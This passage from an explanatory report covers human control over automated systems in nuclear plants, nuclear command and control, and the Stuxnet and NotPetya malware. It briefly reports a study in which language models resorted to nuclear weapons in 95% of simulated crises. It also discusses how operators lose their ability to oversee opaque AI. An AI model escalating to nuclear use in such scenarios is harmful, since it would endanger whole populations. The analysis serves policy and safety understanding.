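where p is the failure rate of each check and β is the proportion of failures with a common cause. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, P is 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about 0.0001008. Both checks now fail together about once in 10,000 transfers, roughly a hundred times as often as before. The table shows what this means for a plant that makes 10,000 transfers a year.

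| Failures with a common cause | Both checks fail | At 10,000 transfers a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Once a century |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | About once in nine years |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | About once a year |
| 50% | About 1 in 2,000 | About five times a year |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | Ten times a year |

In the 10% case, the shared fault accounts for more than 99% of the joint failures. A more careful human checker would hardly help if he still read the same screen, and neither would a third person reading it. The plant would gain more by sending the checker to read the label on the container, or by weighing the container on a scale that is not connected to the AI system. Automation bias raises the shared proportion, because a checker who walks to the shelf but trusts the screen over what he sees there is no longer independent.

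A joint failure causes an accident only if the transfer is dangerous, and even then the plant should have other protections. The percentages are invented, and nobody can yet supply reliable ones. In their 2024 paper on AI, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission state that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. A plant manager would therefore struggle to prove that an AI check fails only once in 1,000 times, let alone show how independent the check is.

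### What regulators expect of AI

The three regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does by itself. They are most cautious about systems whose failure could significantly affect safety or security, and they divide these by whether people can check the output in a reasonable time before anyone acts on it. People could check a system that proposes tomorrow's plutonium movements, but probably not one that directs the robotic arm in real time. The regulators want a robust way to verify any output that people can check. If people cannot check it in time, the system must either work properly or have something more dependable to contain its failures.

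They prefer simple technology as protection. If conventional devices limit an AI system's possible outputs to a safe range, operators can rely on the devices and worry less about the AI. In a plutonium store, racks would physically keep the containers apart even if the AI system planned the moves badly. The same reasoning may rule out AI where something simpler would do. A scale that locked the tank after one batch would probably have prevented the accident at Tokaimura.

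The regulators also doubt that a human supervisor can always rescue a failing system. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but many AI systems give users little information about how they reach an output. An operator may distrust such a system and second-guess everything it does, or she may stop monitoring it because it usually works, at which point she is "no longer an effective backup". The regulators therefore want designers to decide how the system or the operator will recognise that a human must take over, how control will pass to her, and when it may return to the AI. They also suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists, because a plant could otherwise end up with supervisors who have never done the work.

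An AI system needs more than one approval, because conditions change and the model may too. In one of the paper's examples, a plant wants to take a camera system that detects fires in an ordinary building and use it in a room full of safety equipment. The model may perform differently in that room, so its earlier test results are weaker evidence there. Retraining can also make earlier evidence obsolete, so an operator's approval of the old version does not cover the new one.

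This is sensible advice, and it answers the questions about information, time, understanding and power better than most American policy on military AI does. But the three regulators state that the document is neither a requirement nor guidance, and if one of them accepts an AI system, the others don't have to. They expect a licence holder to start from existing nuclear standards, find the gaps that AI creates, and show how it has dealt with them. They think standards written specifically for nuclear AI are unlikely to be ready soon, and that for some uses failure may have such severe consequences that AI would be very hard to justify.

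*Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* covers an NRC workshop on whether the agency's regulatory framework suited AI. The NRC is also rewriting its AI strategy, and the plans described in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* mostly concern the agency's own use of AI, such as to save inspectors administrative work.

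The IAEA's 2025 publication *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* treats AI as an aid under human control and never as a replacement for human expertise, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L’AIEA envisage d’accroître l’efficacité des centrales avec l’IA*. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in December 2025, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy was more ambitious and thought AI could reduce human involvement in running a power plant to 5%. Such a plant could still have excellent human control if the remaining 5% consisted of the decisions that mattered, but a regulator cannot tell from the percentage which decisions those are.

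### Fewer people at the controls

American rules for some reactors are moving in Bahran's direction. Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, an optional licensing route for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Part 53 allows remote operation and smaller crews, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. It also allows "generally licensed" operators, who work under a general licence instead of individual ones from the NRC. The NRC then relies more on the plant's licence holder to judge who is fit to do the job.

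A second route, Part 57, would go further. The NRC proposed it on 1 May 2026 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). According to the NRC's summary, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation, and staffing rules would reflect operators' smaller role. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors.

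Only reactors whose accidents would have limited consequences would qualify. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists two main criteria: a dose of no more than 1 rem at the site boundary in an accident, and no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material. Someone outside the fence would receive at most about three years' worth of natural background radiation, which is a reasonable basis for needing fewer people. If the reactor shuts down and stays cool through physics alone, nobody has to make a quick decision, and such a reactor might run autonomously without using AI at all.

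The case is weaker if safety depends on software that every reactor in the fleet shares. One operator may have plenty of time to deal with one faulty reactor. But if an update introduces the same error in twelve, the reactors no longer fail independently, and she has one-twelfth of the time for each. The three regulators warned of common-cause failure in AI deployed across several reactor sites. The proposal would also allow alternative rules on fitness for duty and fewer full-time resident inspectors, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Eases Rules for Building Tiny Nuclear Power Plants*. The NRC asked for comments on fitness for duty and remote operation by 15 June 2026.

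These rules cover reactors. On 18 June, the NRC (2026) proposed separate changes for fuel plants. Two of the changes recall the Tokaimura accident. Power Magazine reports that a plant could get relief from the criticality alarm requirement by showing, from the laws of physics, that a criticality accident is not credible. The plant would also have to file fewer reports of some kinds.

The alarm proposal is stricter than the reasoning that left JCO without an alarm. JCO's licensing review relied heavily on people following rules, which the laws of physics do not guarantee. A plant that handles only natural uranium in ordinary conditions could reasonably pass the new test, but one with JCO's tank and uranium should fail it. The test's success depends on whether the regulator will reject a bad demonstration. The reduction in reporting deserves more suspicion, since the Japanese regulator stayed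 away from JCO precisely because it had received no reports. The NRC also invited comments on its baseline design criteria for fuel plants, which require new plants to follow the double contingency principle, but inviting comments does not amount to proposing to drop the principle.

The proposed changes would also speed up the review of fuel plants that the Department of Energy had already authorised under a pilot programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026). A similar rule for reactors became final in October 2026. It lets applicants reuse test data from the Energy and Defense departments, but they remain responsible for meeting every requirement, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

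The NRC has promised to continue its independent reviews, but it has fewer experienced people to carry them out. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes unusually high staff losses and a White House plan to cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. The first AI system to control nuclear material would need reviewers who have seen a process fail.

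### AI in materials work so far

AI is used much less in handling nuclear materials than these rules might suggest. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that the industry had limited experience of deploying AI for safety or security, and that most activity was research. Their examples of a glove-box robot and a turbine maintenance adviser were both hypothetical.

The tools already in use mainly handle information. Commercial plants have AI assistants, and the NRC wants its own systems to find documents for technical reviewers. In both cases a person makes the decision, although a reviewer may never learn of a document the system missed. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said the agency must get the benefits of AI without compromising the quality or independence of its decisions.

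Some of the more specific trials have been in safeguards work. IAEA inspectors check seals on containers and review large numbers of camera images from civil plants, and researchers have tested software that picks out the images worth a closer look. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, has built a prototype assistant called Inspecta to help with tasks such as comparing seal numbers with a list. The inspector still makes the findings, and the IAEA still draws the conclusion about the country. But if the software discards an image of someone moving a container, the inspector won't see the mistake and can't correct it. Someone should therefore also check a random sample of the discarded images.

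Accounting for nuclear material is a natural use for AI because plants produce years of measurements, and a model might find a pattern of small losses that a human would miss. The model would be safest as an extra check on the ledger. If it also filled in missing entries, a custodian who signed for one would be accountable for a quantity that nobody had measured.

### Who pays and who is to blame

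If an AI system contributes to a release of plutonium, nuclear liability law makes it fairly easy to decide who must compensate the neighbours. The main international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the plant's operator liable regardless of fault. They also direct claims to the operator alone, so a claimant need not sue the companies that supplied the equipment or software. Japan has a similar law. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act achieves much the same financial result differently, by covering suppliers under the plant's insurance or a government indemnity.

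A farmer whose land is contaminated has to show that the plant caused his loss, but not whether the fault lay with a bad sensor, a badly trained model or a tired shift engineer. This helps him greatly when the evidence consists of software that even its makers can't fully explain. The operator must also carry insurance or another financial guarantee, so there is more likely to be money to pay his claim.

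The protection has limits. Many countries cap the operator's liability. Claims under the original Vienna Convention normally expire ten years after the accident, although some cancers take longer to appear. These treaties were written for civil nuclear work, and a government weapons plant may fall under different arrangements.

Paying compensation for a nuclear accident does not establish who was to blame. After Tokaimura, news reports put JCO's expected compensation bill at at least $93 million, and a separate criminal trial found six employees negligent. By contrast, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster Trial Ends With Acquittals of 3 Executives* (Dooley, Yamamitsu and Inoue, 2019) reports that after the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, a court cleared three former executives of criminal negligence while their company, Tepco, still faced civil claims. The judges held that the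 men could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. Space Daily reports that a final ruling in March 2025 ended the only criminal trial over the accident.

Foreseeability could likewise protect managers if an AI system fails in a way that no test revealed. The defence should be weaker for a manager who knew that nobody could predict the system's failures and installed it without a simpler device to contain them, because she could have foreseen that it would make some mistake, even if she could not have foreseen which one.

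Liability law does less to prevent accidents than a regulator that can close the plant. An operator with insurance and a cap on its liability doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppliers risk even less, because the law directs claims to the operator. Under the Vienna Convention, the operator can generally recover what it paid only from a supplier whose written contract allows it, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. An operator that wants an AI developer to bear some of the cost of a faulty model therefore has to negotiate that when it buys the system.

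## Nuclear weapons: the promise to keep a human in the loop

Governments have set stricter limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons than in plutonium handling or offensive cyber operations. Under the 2024 US framework, agencies could use AI for high-impact work if they followed the framework's safeguards, but they could not use it to remove humans from the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. Other nuclear-armed states have made similar promises, but most of those promises are not backed by a legal ban.

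The promises concern nuclear command, control and communications, which is the system of sensors, computers, links and people that a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. The American system has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, and some of them, including early-warning sensors, already use simpler forms of AI. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore does not rule out using AI in the system.

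### Five commitments

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments pledged that people would stay in control of, and take part in, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision about nuclear use. This goes further than promising that a person will make the final choice, because it also covers supplying the facts, assessments and options on which a leader acts, and carrying out the order. But the governments did not define "critical". Officials might regard software that filters noise out of satellite images as routine data processing, although its mistakes could hide a missile or show one that isn't there.

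The White House used almost the same words in the 2024 framework. The framework barred agencies from removing the human in the loop from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, so software was not allowed to call off a nuclear attack by itself either.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the decision but not the preparation of the evidence and options behind it. Congress addressed how the decision is carried out. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the existing principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use requires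 "positive human actions". Somebody must act to carry out the order, but the clause does not require anybody to have checked the warning that prompted it.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) has the broadest wording. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies.

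| Commitment | What people must control | Standing after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and US pledge, 2022 | Critical steps in informing and executing the decision | Political pledge |
| US framework, 2024 | The same steps, for the president's decisions | Rescinded |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision | Political statement |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | In force, as a statement of policy |
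| UN resolution, 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system | Not legally binding |

### Who voted against the UN resolution

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, three years after making their own pledge. The other opponents were Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China did not vote against it, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or opposed it.

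The Americans said they rejected a companion resolution on military AI in general because they feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That argument fits the nuclear resolution poorly, since the resolution created no regime and left reporting voluntary. A more natural objection is that it is too broad. A demand for human control over an entire communications system might cover automatic relays that no government wants a person to supervise, whereas the 2022 pledge covered only critical actions.

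Russia had already explained its objection to such language in comments to the UN in December 2024. It accepted human control as an important constraint on military AI and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

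### What remains after June 2026

President Trump rescinded the 2024 framework, including its ban on taking humans out of nuclear decisions, and the new memorandum does not replace that ban. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption.

The repeal did not change American policy on nuclear use. In May 2026, weeks before the repeal, the administration reported to the NPT conference that it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions. The defence act also remains in force, since a president cannot rescind a statute. But the act's provision is a statement of policy and covers only the execution of those decisions. An agency that let software assess an apparent attack with nobody checking the result would break the administration's pledge but might not break the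 statute.

None of the international commitments is a treaty obligation. Biden left office two months after his statement with Xi. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) also points out that the State Department's first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI included the human-control pledge, but the current version omits it.

The NPT conference of April and May 2026 was a chance for all five recognised nuclear powers to agree on common wording. An early draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) records that the conference president replaced this with a reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. Russia had called the original wording unnecessary, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026).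 The conference then ended without any agreed document.

Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. They may be right, but Russia had also told the same conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its own nuclear forces. Russia may have wanted to stay free to choose its own wording and change it later.

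*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May. In July, however, the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the promise. When India restated the principle in October 2026, it referred, like Biden and Xi, only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its delegate told a UN committee that humans should make that decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

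### Petrov's report

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers showed one American missile approaching, then four more. Petrov's job was to report the warning to his superiors, who would alert the country's leaders. Instead, he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system misidentified as the glow of missile engines.

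Petrov later explained that a real American attack would probably have begun with far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar gave no confirmation, but he was still not certain that he was right.

He could answer "yes" to the question about information, although his information was incomplete. He knew which sensors had raised the alarm and could compare them with others. He had a stronger "yes" on understanding, because he was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses. His "yes" on time is doubtful, because a missile from the United States would take roughly half an hour to arrive and his superiors needed most of that, which left him only minutes.

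Petrov could neither launch a missile nor prevent a launch. His reports only helped inform somebody else's decision, and the officers above him could have rejected his judgment. The 2022 pledge would cover his work if his government considered it critical. The Biden and Xi statement would not clearly cover it, because software could have replaced Petrov while the Soviet leader kept full control of the decision. The American defence act would not clearly cover it either, because it protects human action only after the decision.

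### If software had merged the evidence

Suppose software had combined the satellite and radar data and ranked the possible explanations before Petrov saw anything, and his screen had read "missile attack, high confidence". He would not have known that the satellites indicated an attack while the radar showed nothing, which was much of the information he had. He would also have had to understand how the software weighed conflicting sensors, which is harder than knowing that a satellite system is new. He might have gained a minute or two. He could still have reported a false alarm, but he would have been contradicting a system that seemed to have considered everything.

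A confidence figure can mislead him even if it is accurate. Suppose the satellites detect 99% of real attacks and raise a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a particular night is 1 in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is

P = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001)

or about 1%. An officer who reads "99% reliable" as a 99% chance of attack is wrong by a factor of a hundred. During a grave crisis, the chance of an attack before any alarm might be 1 in 100. The same alarm would then be real about 91% of the time.

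Now suppose that enough time has passed for radar to detect 90% of real attacks, that it never gives a false alarm, and that it shows nothing. The chance of an attack falls from 1% to about 0.1% on the ordinary night, and from 91% to 50% in the crisis. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether an officer can wait for a second sensor. The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was to begin with, which is a judgment about the other government's intentions. Software that displays a single probability already has that judgment built in, and its users may not know.

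Good software could have helped Petrov by displaying the disagreement between the sensors and flagging that five missiles made little sense as an opening attack. But its designers would have had to anticipate this kind of error, and they could not have trained it on real nuclear attacks between the superpowers, because there have been none. The satellites were tracking brightness, so they failed in the same way as the image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves.

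### The case for AI in warning and communications

The main argument for AI is that it could give leaders more time. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI could improve early warning by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Faster analysis might leave a president ten minutes to think instead of eight. AI could also catch errors that a tired officer would miss, such as two sensors reporting the same object as two missiles. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, expected AI to improve decisions and speed up data-sharing with allies. He also wanted research into AI's possible unintended effects on nuclear decisions.

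His successor told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped staff analyse and interpret large streams of data. This suggests that AI already shapes some of what commanders know, though it does not show that AI plays any part in launching weapons.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thinks the same speed could weaken human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them. In a crisis, an algorithm might give a president a list of possible strikes to choose from, and she might never learn which options the software had left out. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who saw no dramatic break in Trump's new memorandum, is more worried about nuclear systems. He warned that using AI to merge different sources into one picture could create "false confidence" in the information leaders receive.

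Generative AI adds the risk that a system will present invented information convincingly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. This result is a reason not to let such a model draft the options from which a human chooses, although a simulation with nothing at stake is weak evidence about a military system. The commentary also argues that fear of AI launching missiles distracts from more realistic threats.

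Extra minutes also help only if leaders use them to think. If military planners respond to faster warning by demanding a faster decision, the president gains no time to do so. In the 2022 paper, the three Western governments promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. This promise receives less attention than the human-control pledge, but it bears more directly on Petrov's problem. AI is easier to justify when it adds an independent warning of error than when it replaces several conflicting reports with one conclusion.

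Kimball proposes "firebreaks" that would keep AI in early-warning systems physically disconnected from the authority to launch. He would also rule out AI-assisted software for choosing nuclear targets. A physical break would prevent software from starting a war by itself, but it would do little about false confidence, because the president could still act on the disconnected system's output.

### Why other states cannot check the promise

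The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's nuclear weapons. Satellite images, which governments can use to count missile launchers, cannot show whether an officer checked an assessment or just passed it on. Inspecting a command centre would not settle the matter either, since the host could change the software after the inspector left. Nuclear powers are also unlikely to allow such inspections, because details of their command systems would help an enemy attack them.

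An inspector would also need a standard to check against, and the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits on how governments may use AI in nuclear operations. Two states could both claim to have a human in the loop even if one employs a large team of analysts and the other has a president who approves whatever appears on a screen.

Doubt about the promise can be dangerous even when every government is keeping it. A government that suspects its rival of automating its response may expect a faster attack and give itself less time to decide. The rival then sees the change and suspects that government of the same thing.

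Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI tools they use and the precautions they take. Such reports can reveal when two governments mean different things by human control, although they can't prove that a person is in control. The UN resolution also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, where other governments can ask questions.

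Governments could also rely less on the promise. Kimball calls on them to abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. A country whose weapons can survive a first strike can wait for better evidence, and its officers would have longer than Petrov did to find out whether an alarm was real.

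## Stuxnet and NotPetya: malware that spread beyond its targets

Governments promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, was sent into the Natanz plant in Iran to damage uranium-enrichment machines without a person approving each step. In June 2017, NotPetya destroyed data on computers in Ukraine and then around the world. Neither used AI in today's sense, because both followed instructions that people had written beforehand. But both copied themselves from one computer to another, and their makers could not supervise every copy, so they had to exercise any control before release.

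### Stuxnet's target

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin it as a gas at very high speed. Iran's standard model was fragile and often broke. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, an analysis of the malware and the plant, concludes that Stuxnet's makers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives without destroying them all at once. Doing so would have exposed the sabotage, and Iran could have replaced the machines, since in the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock.

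Stuxnet had at least two main forms. Someone submitted the earlier one to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no security company understood what it was at the time. It interfered with the system that protects the centrifuges when some of them fail, and it could spread only through one type of engineering file. The later form, which appeared in June 2009, interfered with the centrifuges' speed and could spread much more widely. Langner suggests that the makers may have needed this wider spread because they had lost their direct route into the plant.

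During an attack by the earlier form of Stuxnet, the operators' screens would have shown normal readings. The staff were formally in control of the plant but lacked the information to exercise that control. Langner thinks they could have detected the later form by ear, since a group of centrifuges slowing almost to a stop would have changed the noise in the hall. This check did not depend on the infected equipment, though the staff would have had to take off their ear protection.

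### Limits set before release

The computers that mattered most at Natanz were probably not connected to the internet. Symantec, a security company whose researchers took Stuxnet apart, concluded that the makers had therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. They could not count on sending it new orders or calling it back. Instead, they limited it in advance in three ways:

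- **Target.** The program began its sabotage only if it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment.
- **Spread.** It was mostly confined to local networks and removable drives, and a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers.
- **Time.** The later versions would stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

The limit on targets seems to have worked, as there is no well-documented case of Stuxnet damaging machinery anywhere else, but the limit on spread did not keep the program near its target. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers and seen infections in more than 155 countries. About 60% of the computers were in Iran, leaving roughly 40,000 elsewhere. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that contacted the makers' servers.

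Symantec also collected 3,280 copies of Stuxnet, each containing a history of the computers it had passed through. The researchers used these histories to trace about 12,000 infections, across 1,800 network domains, to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Symantec attributed the spread to the five organisations' connections with their partners.

A maximum of three infections per USB stick sounds strict, but it restricts each copy and not the total. Suppose that every infected computer infects three others. Starting from one computer, the total after n rounds is

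N = (3^(n+1) − 1) / 2

or 88,573 after ten rounds. Real outbreaks are less regular, and many infected computers pass nothing on. But an outbreak reliably dies out only if each infected computer infects fewer than one other on average, and a maximum of three does not ensure that.

The end date was also a weak limit because it came three years after the first of the later versions appeared and two years after the discovery of Stuxnet. Nor does an end date prevent a program's makers from releasing another version. The earliest known version was set to stop on 4 July 2009, but its makers had completed a successor on 22 June.

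Symantec thought Stuxnet's makers might have accepted "collateral damage" to other computers in order to reach their target. If so, somebody should answer for that decision. American officials gave a different explanation, which David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012: a programming error had let Stuxnet escape from Natanz. Symantec's records fit the first explanation better, since they show infections spreading through ordinary contacts between organisations. However, Symantec recovered only a small sample of the copies.

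### The disputed damage at Natanz

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which relied on reports by IAEA inspectors. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. Officials close to the IAEA put normal breakage at up to 10% a year, or about 870 centrifuges, which is about 220 in three months. Most of the losses seem to have occurred between November and late January, so losing 1,000 was well outside the normal range.

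This does not prove that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. Albright and colleagues also considered a badly made batch of centrifuges as a possible cause, although that would not explain why the machines had run for so long before failing. They could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet targeted, and neither could the IAEA. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. Langner is confident about what Stuxnet's makers intended but accepts that the actual result is unclear.

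Even if Stuxnet broke the centrifuges, it may not have delayed Iran's nuclear programme much. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank. This growth alone does not show that the sabotage failed, because the stockpile might have grown faster without it. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years.

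This uncertainty is partly due to the makers' restraint, because damage that looks like ordinary breakage is hard for outsiders to measure. It may have been hard for the makers to measure too. Whoever authorised the operation could not easily have learned whether it was worth the infections it caused elsewhere.

### Who answered for Stuxnet

No government has claimed responsibility for Stuxnet, although many people believe that the United States and Israel created it, as WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) reports. Sanger reported, based on interviews with officials, that President Bush began the operation and President Obama continued it after Stuxnet had become public. If this is right, two presidents could have been asked to justify the operation, but neither did so in public.

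Langner found the officials who spoke to Sanger suspiciously eager to take credit. Speaking anonymously, they could describe a success without having to explain why Stuxnet had infected computers in more than 150 countries. The only American official known to have been prosecuted in connection with Stuxnet was General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His case concerned the secrecy of the operation, not its effects. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his contacts with reporters, and Obama later pardoned him.

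Other sabotage may go undiscovered for even longer. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes a program that corrupted simulations of nuclear weapons tests, probably in Iran. Researchers found the program years ago but only recently worked out what it was for.

### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. It resembled ransomware, which criminals use to lock files until the owner pays, but paying did not recover the files. The attack began among users of an accounting program common in Ukraine. Multinational companies with offices there also used the program, and NotPetya spread from those offices through the companies' internal networks. Using the program showed only that a company did business in Ukraine, which is a poor basis for choosing whose data to destroy.

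Stuxnet sabotaged only machinery that matched a detailed description. NotPetya had no known check of this kind and damaged most of the computers it could reach. The Danish shipping company Maersk had ports closed around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In the United States, the malware reached Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports that Heritage Valley lost patient histories, laboratory records, and the computer systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery. Those systems were down for about a week, and the administrative ones for almost a month.

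### The damage estimates

The figures for NotPetya's cost vary widely because they measure different things. The American indictment put the combined losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion: TNT Express (FedEx's delivery company), Heritage Valley, and a large pharmaceutical company. Separately, Maersk spent as much as $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, according to Fortune (2018). The White House spoke of "billions of dollars" without giving a breakdown. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* mentions estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide, but not how they were calculated.

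Axios reports that the security company ESET placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine. If that means 80% of the financial losses, and the total was $10 billion, Ukraine would have lost $8 billion, or about 7% of its national income that year. That is hard to believe, so ESET was probably counting infected computers, or the $10 billion is too high. The indictment's figure is narrower but more dependable, since prosecutors would have to defend it in court.

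### Accusation, indictment and payment

Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, and the United States followed within hours. Both governments were saying who carried out the attack. Whether international law treats it as an act of the Russian state is a separate question. The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences", but its short statement contained no evidence. Asked what the consequences would be, an official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves," according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). The following month, the US Treasury sanctioned the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and cited NotPetya among its reasons. Russia denied involvement.

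In October 2020, an American grand jury indicted six GRU officers for NotPetya and several other attacks. The Department of Justice accused four of them, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of NotPetya. Its summary of the charges does not identify the commander who ordered the release and could have refused to use the malware.

The indictment was still a more serious attempt at accountability than anything that followed Stuxnet, because it accused named individuals of specific acts. But no court has tested the accusations. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and none of the six is publicly known to have stood trial. Without a conviction, an American court cannot order them to compensate the hospitals.

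The victims and their insurers paid instead. Some insurers refused, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. The pharmaceutical company Merck sued its insurers, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled in Merck's favour in 2023 before the parties settled. This shifted some of the cost to the insurers. Unlike people living near a civil nuclear plant, Heritage Valley had no defendant from which it could realistically recover damages.

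### The four questions applied

Each program did several things, and the makers' control over them differed. The table applies the four questions about information, time, understanding and power.

| Question | Stuxnet's sabotage | Stuxnet's spread | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, the makers knew the plant in detail | Doubtful, since they could hardly list every partner's network | No sign that they knew whose computers it would reach |
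| Time | Yes, before release | Yes, before release | Yes, before release |
| Understanding | Probably, for the equipment | They knew that it copied itself, but perhaps not how far it would go | They should have known that it could leave Ukraine |
| Power | Only through the target conditions | Little once copies had left the first organisations | None known after release |

Stuxnet's makers could test its attack on the plant's control equipment, so they had more control over that than over how it spread. Symantec thought they would have needed a copy of the equipment and perhaps six months' work by five to ten main developers. Nobody could have built a similar copy of all the relationships between five organisations and their suppliers and customers to test the spread. One version infected its first target only 12 hours after its makers finished it, which left little time to review that exact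 version, although they may have tested most of it earlier.

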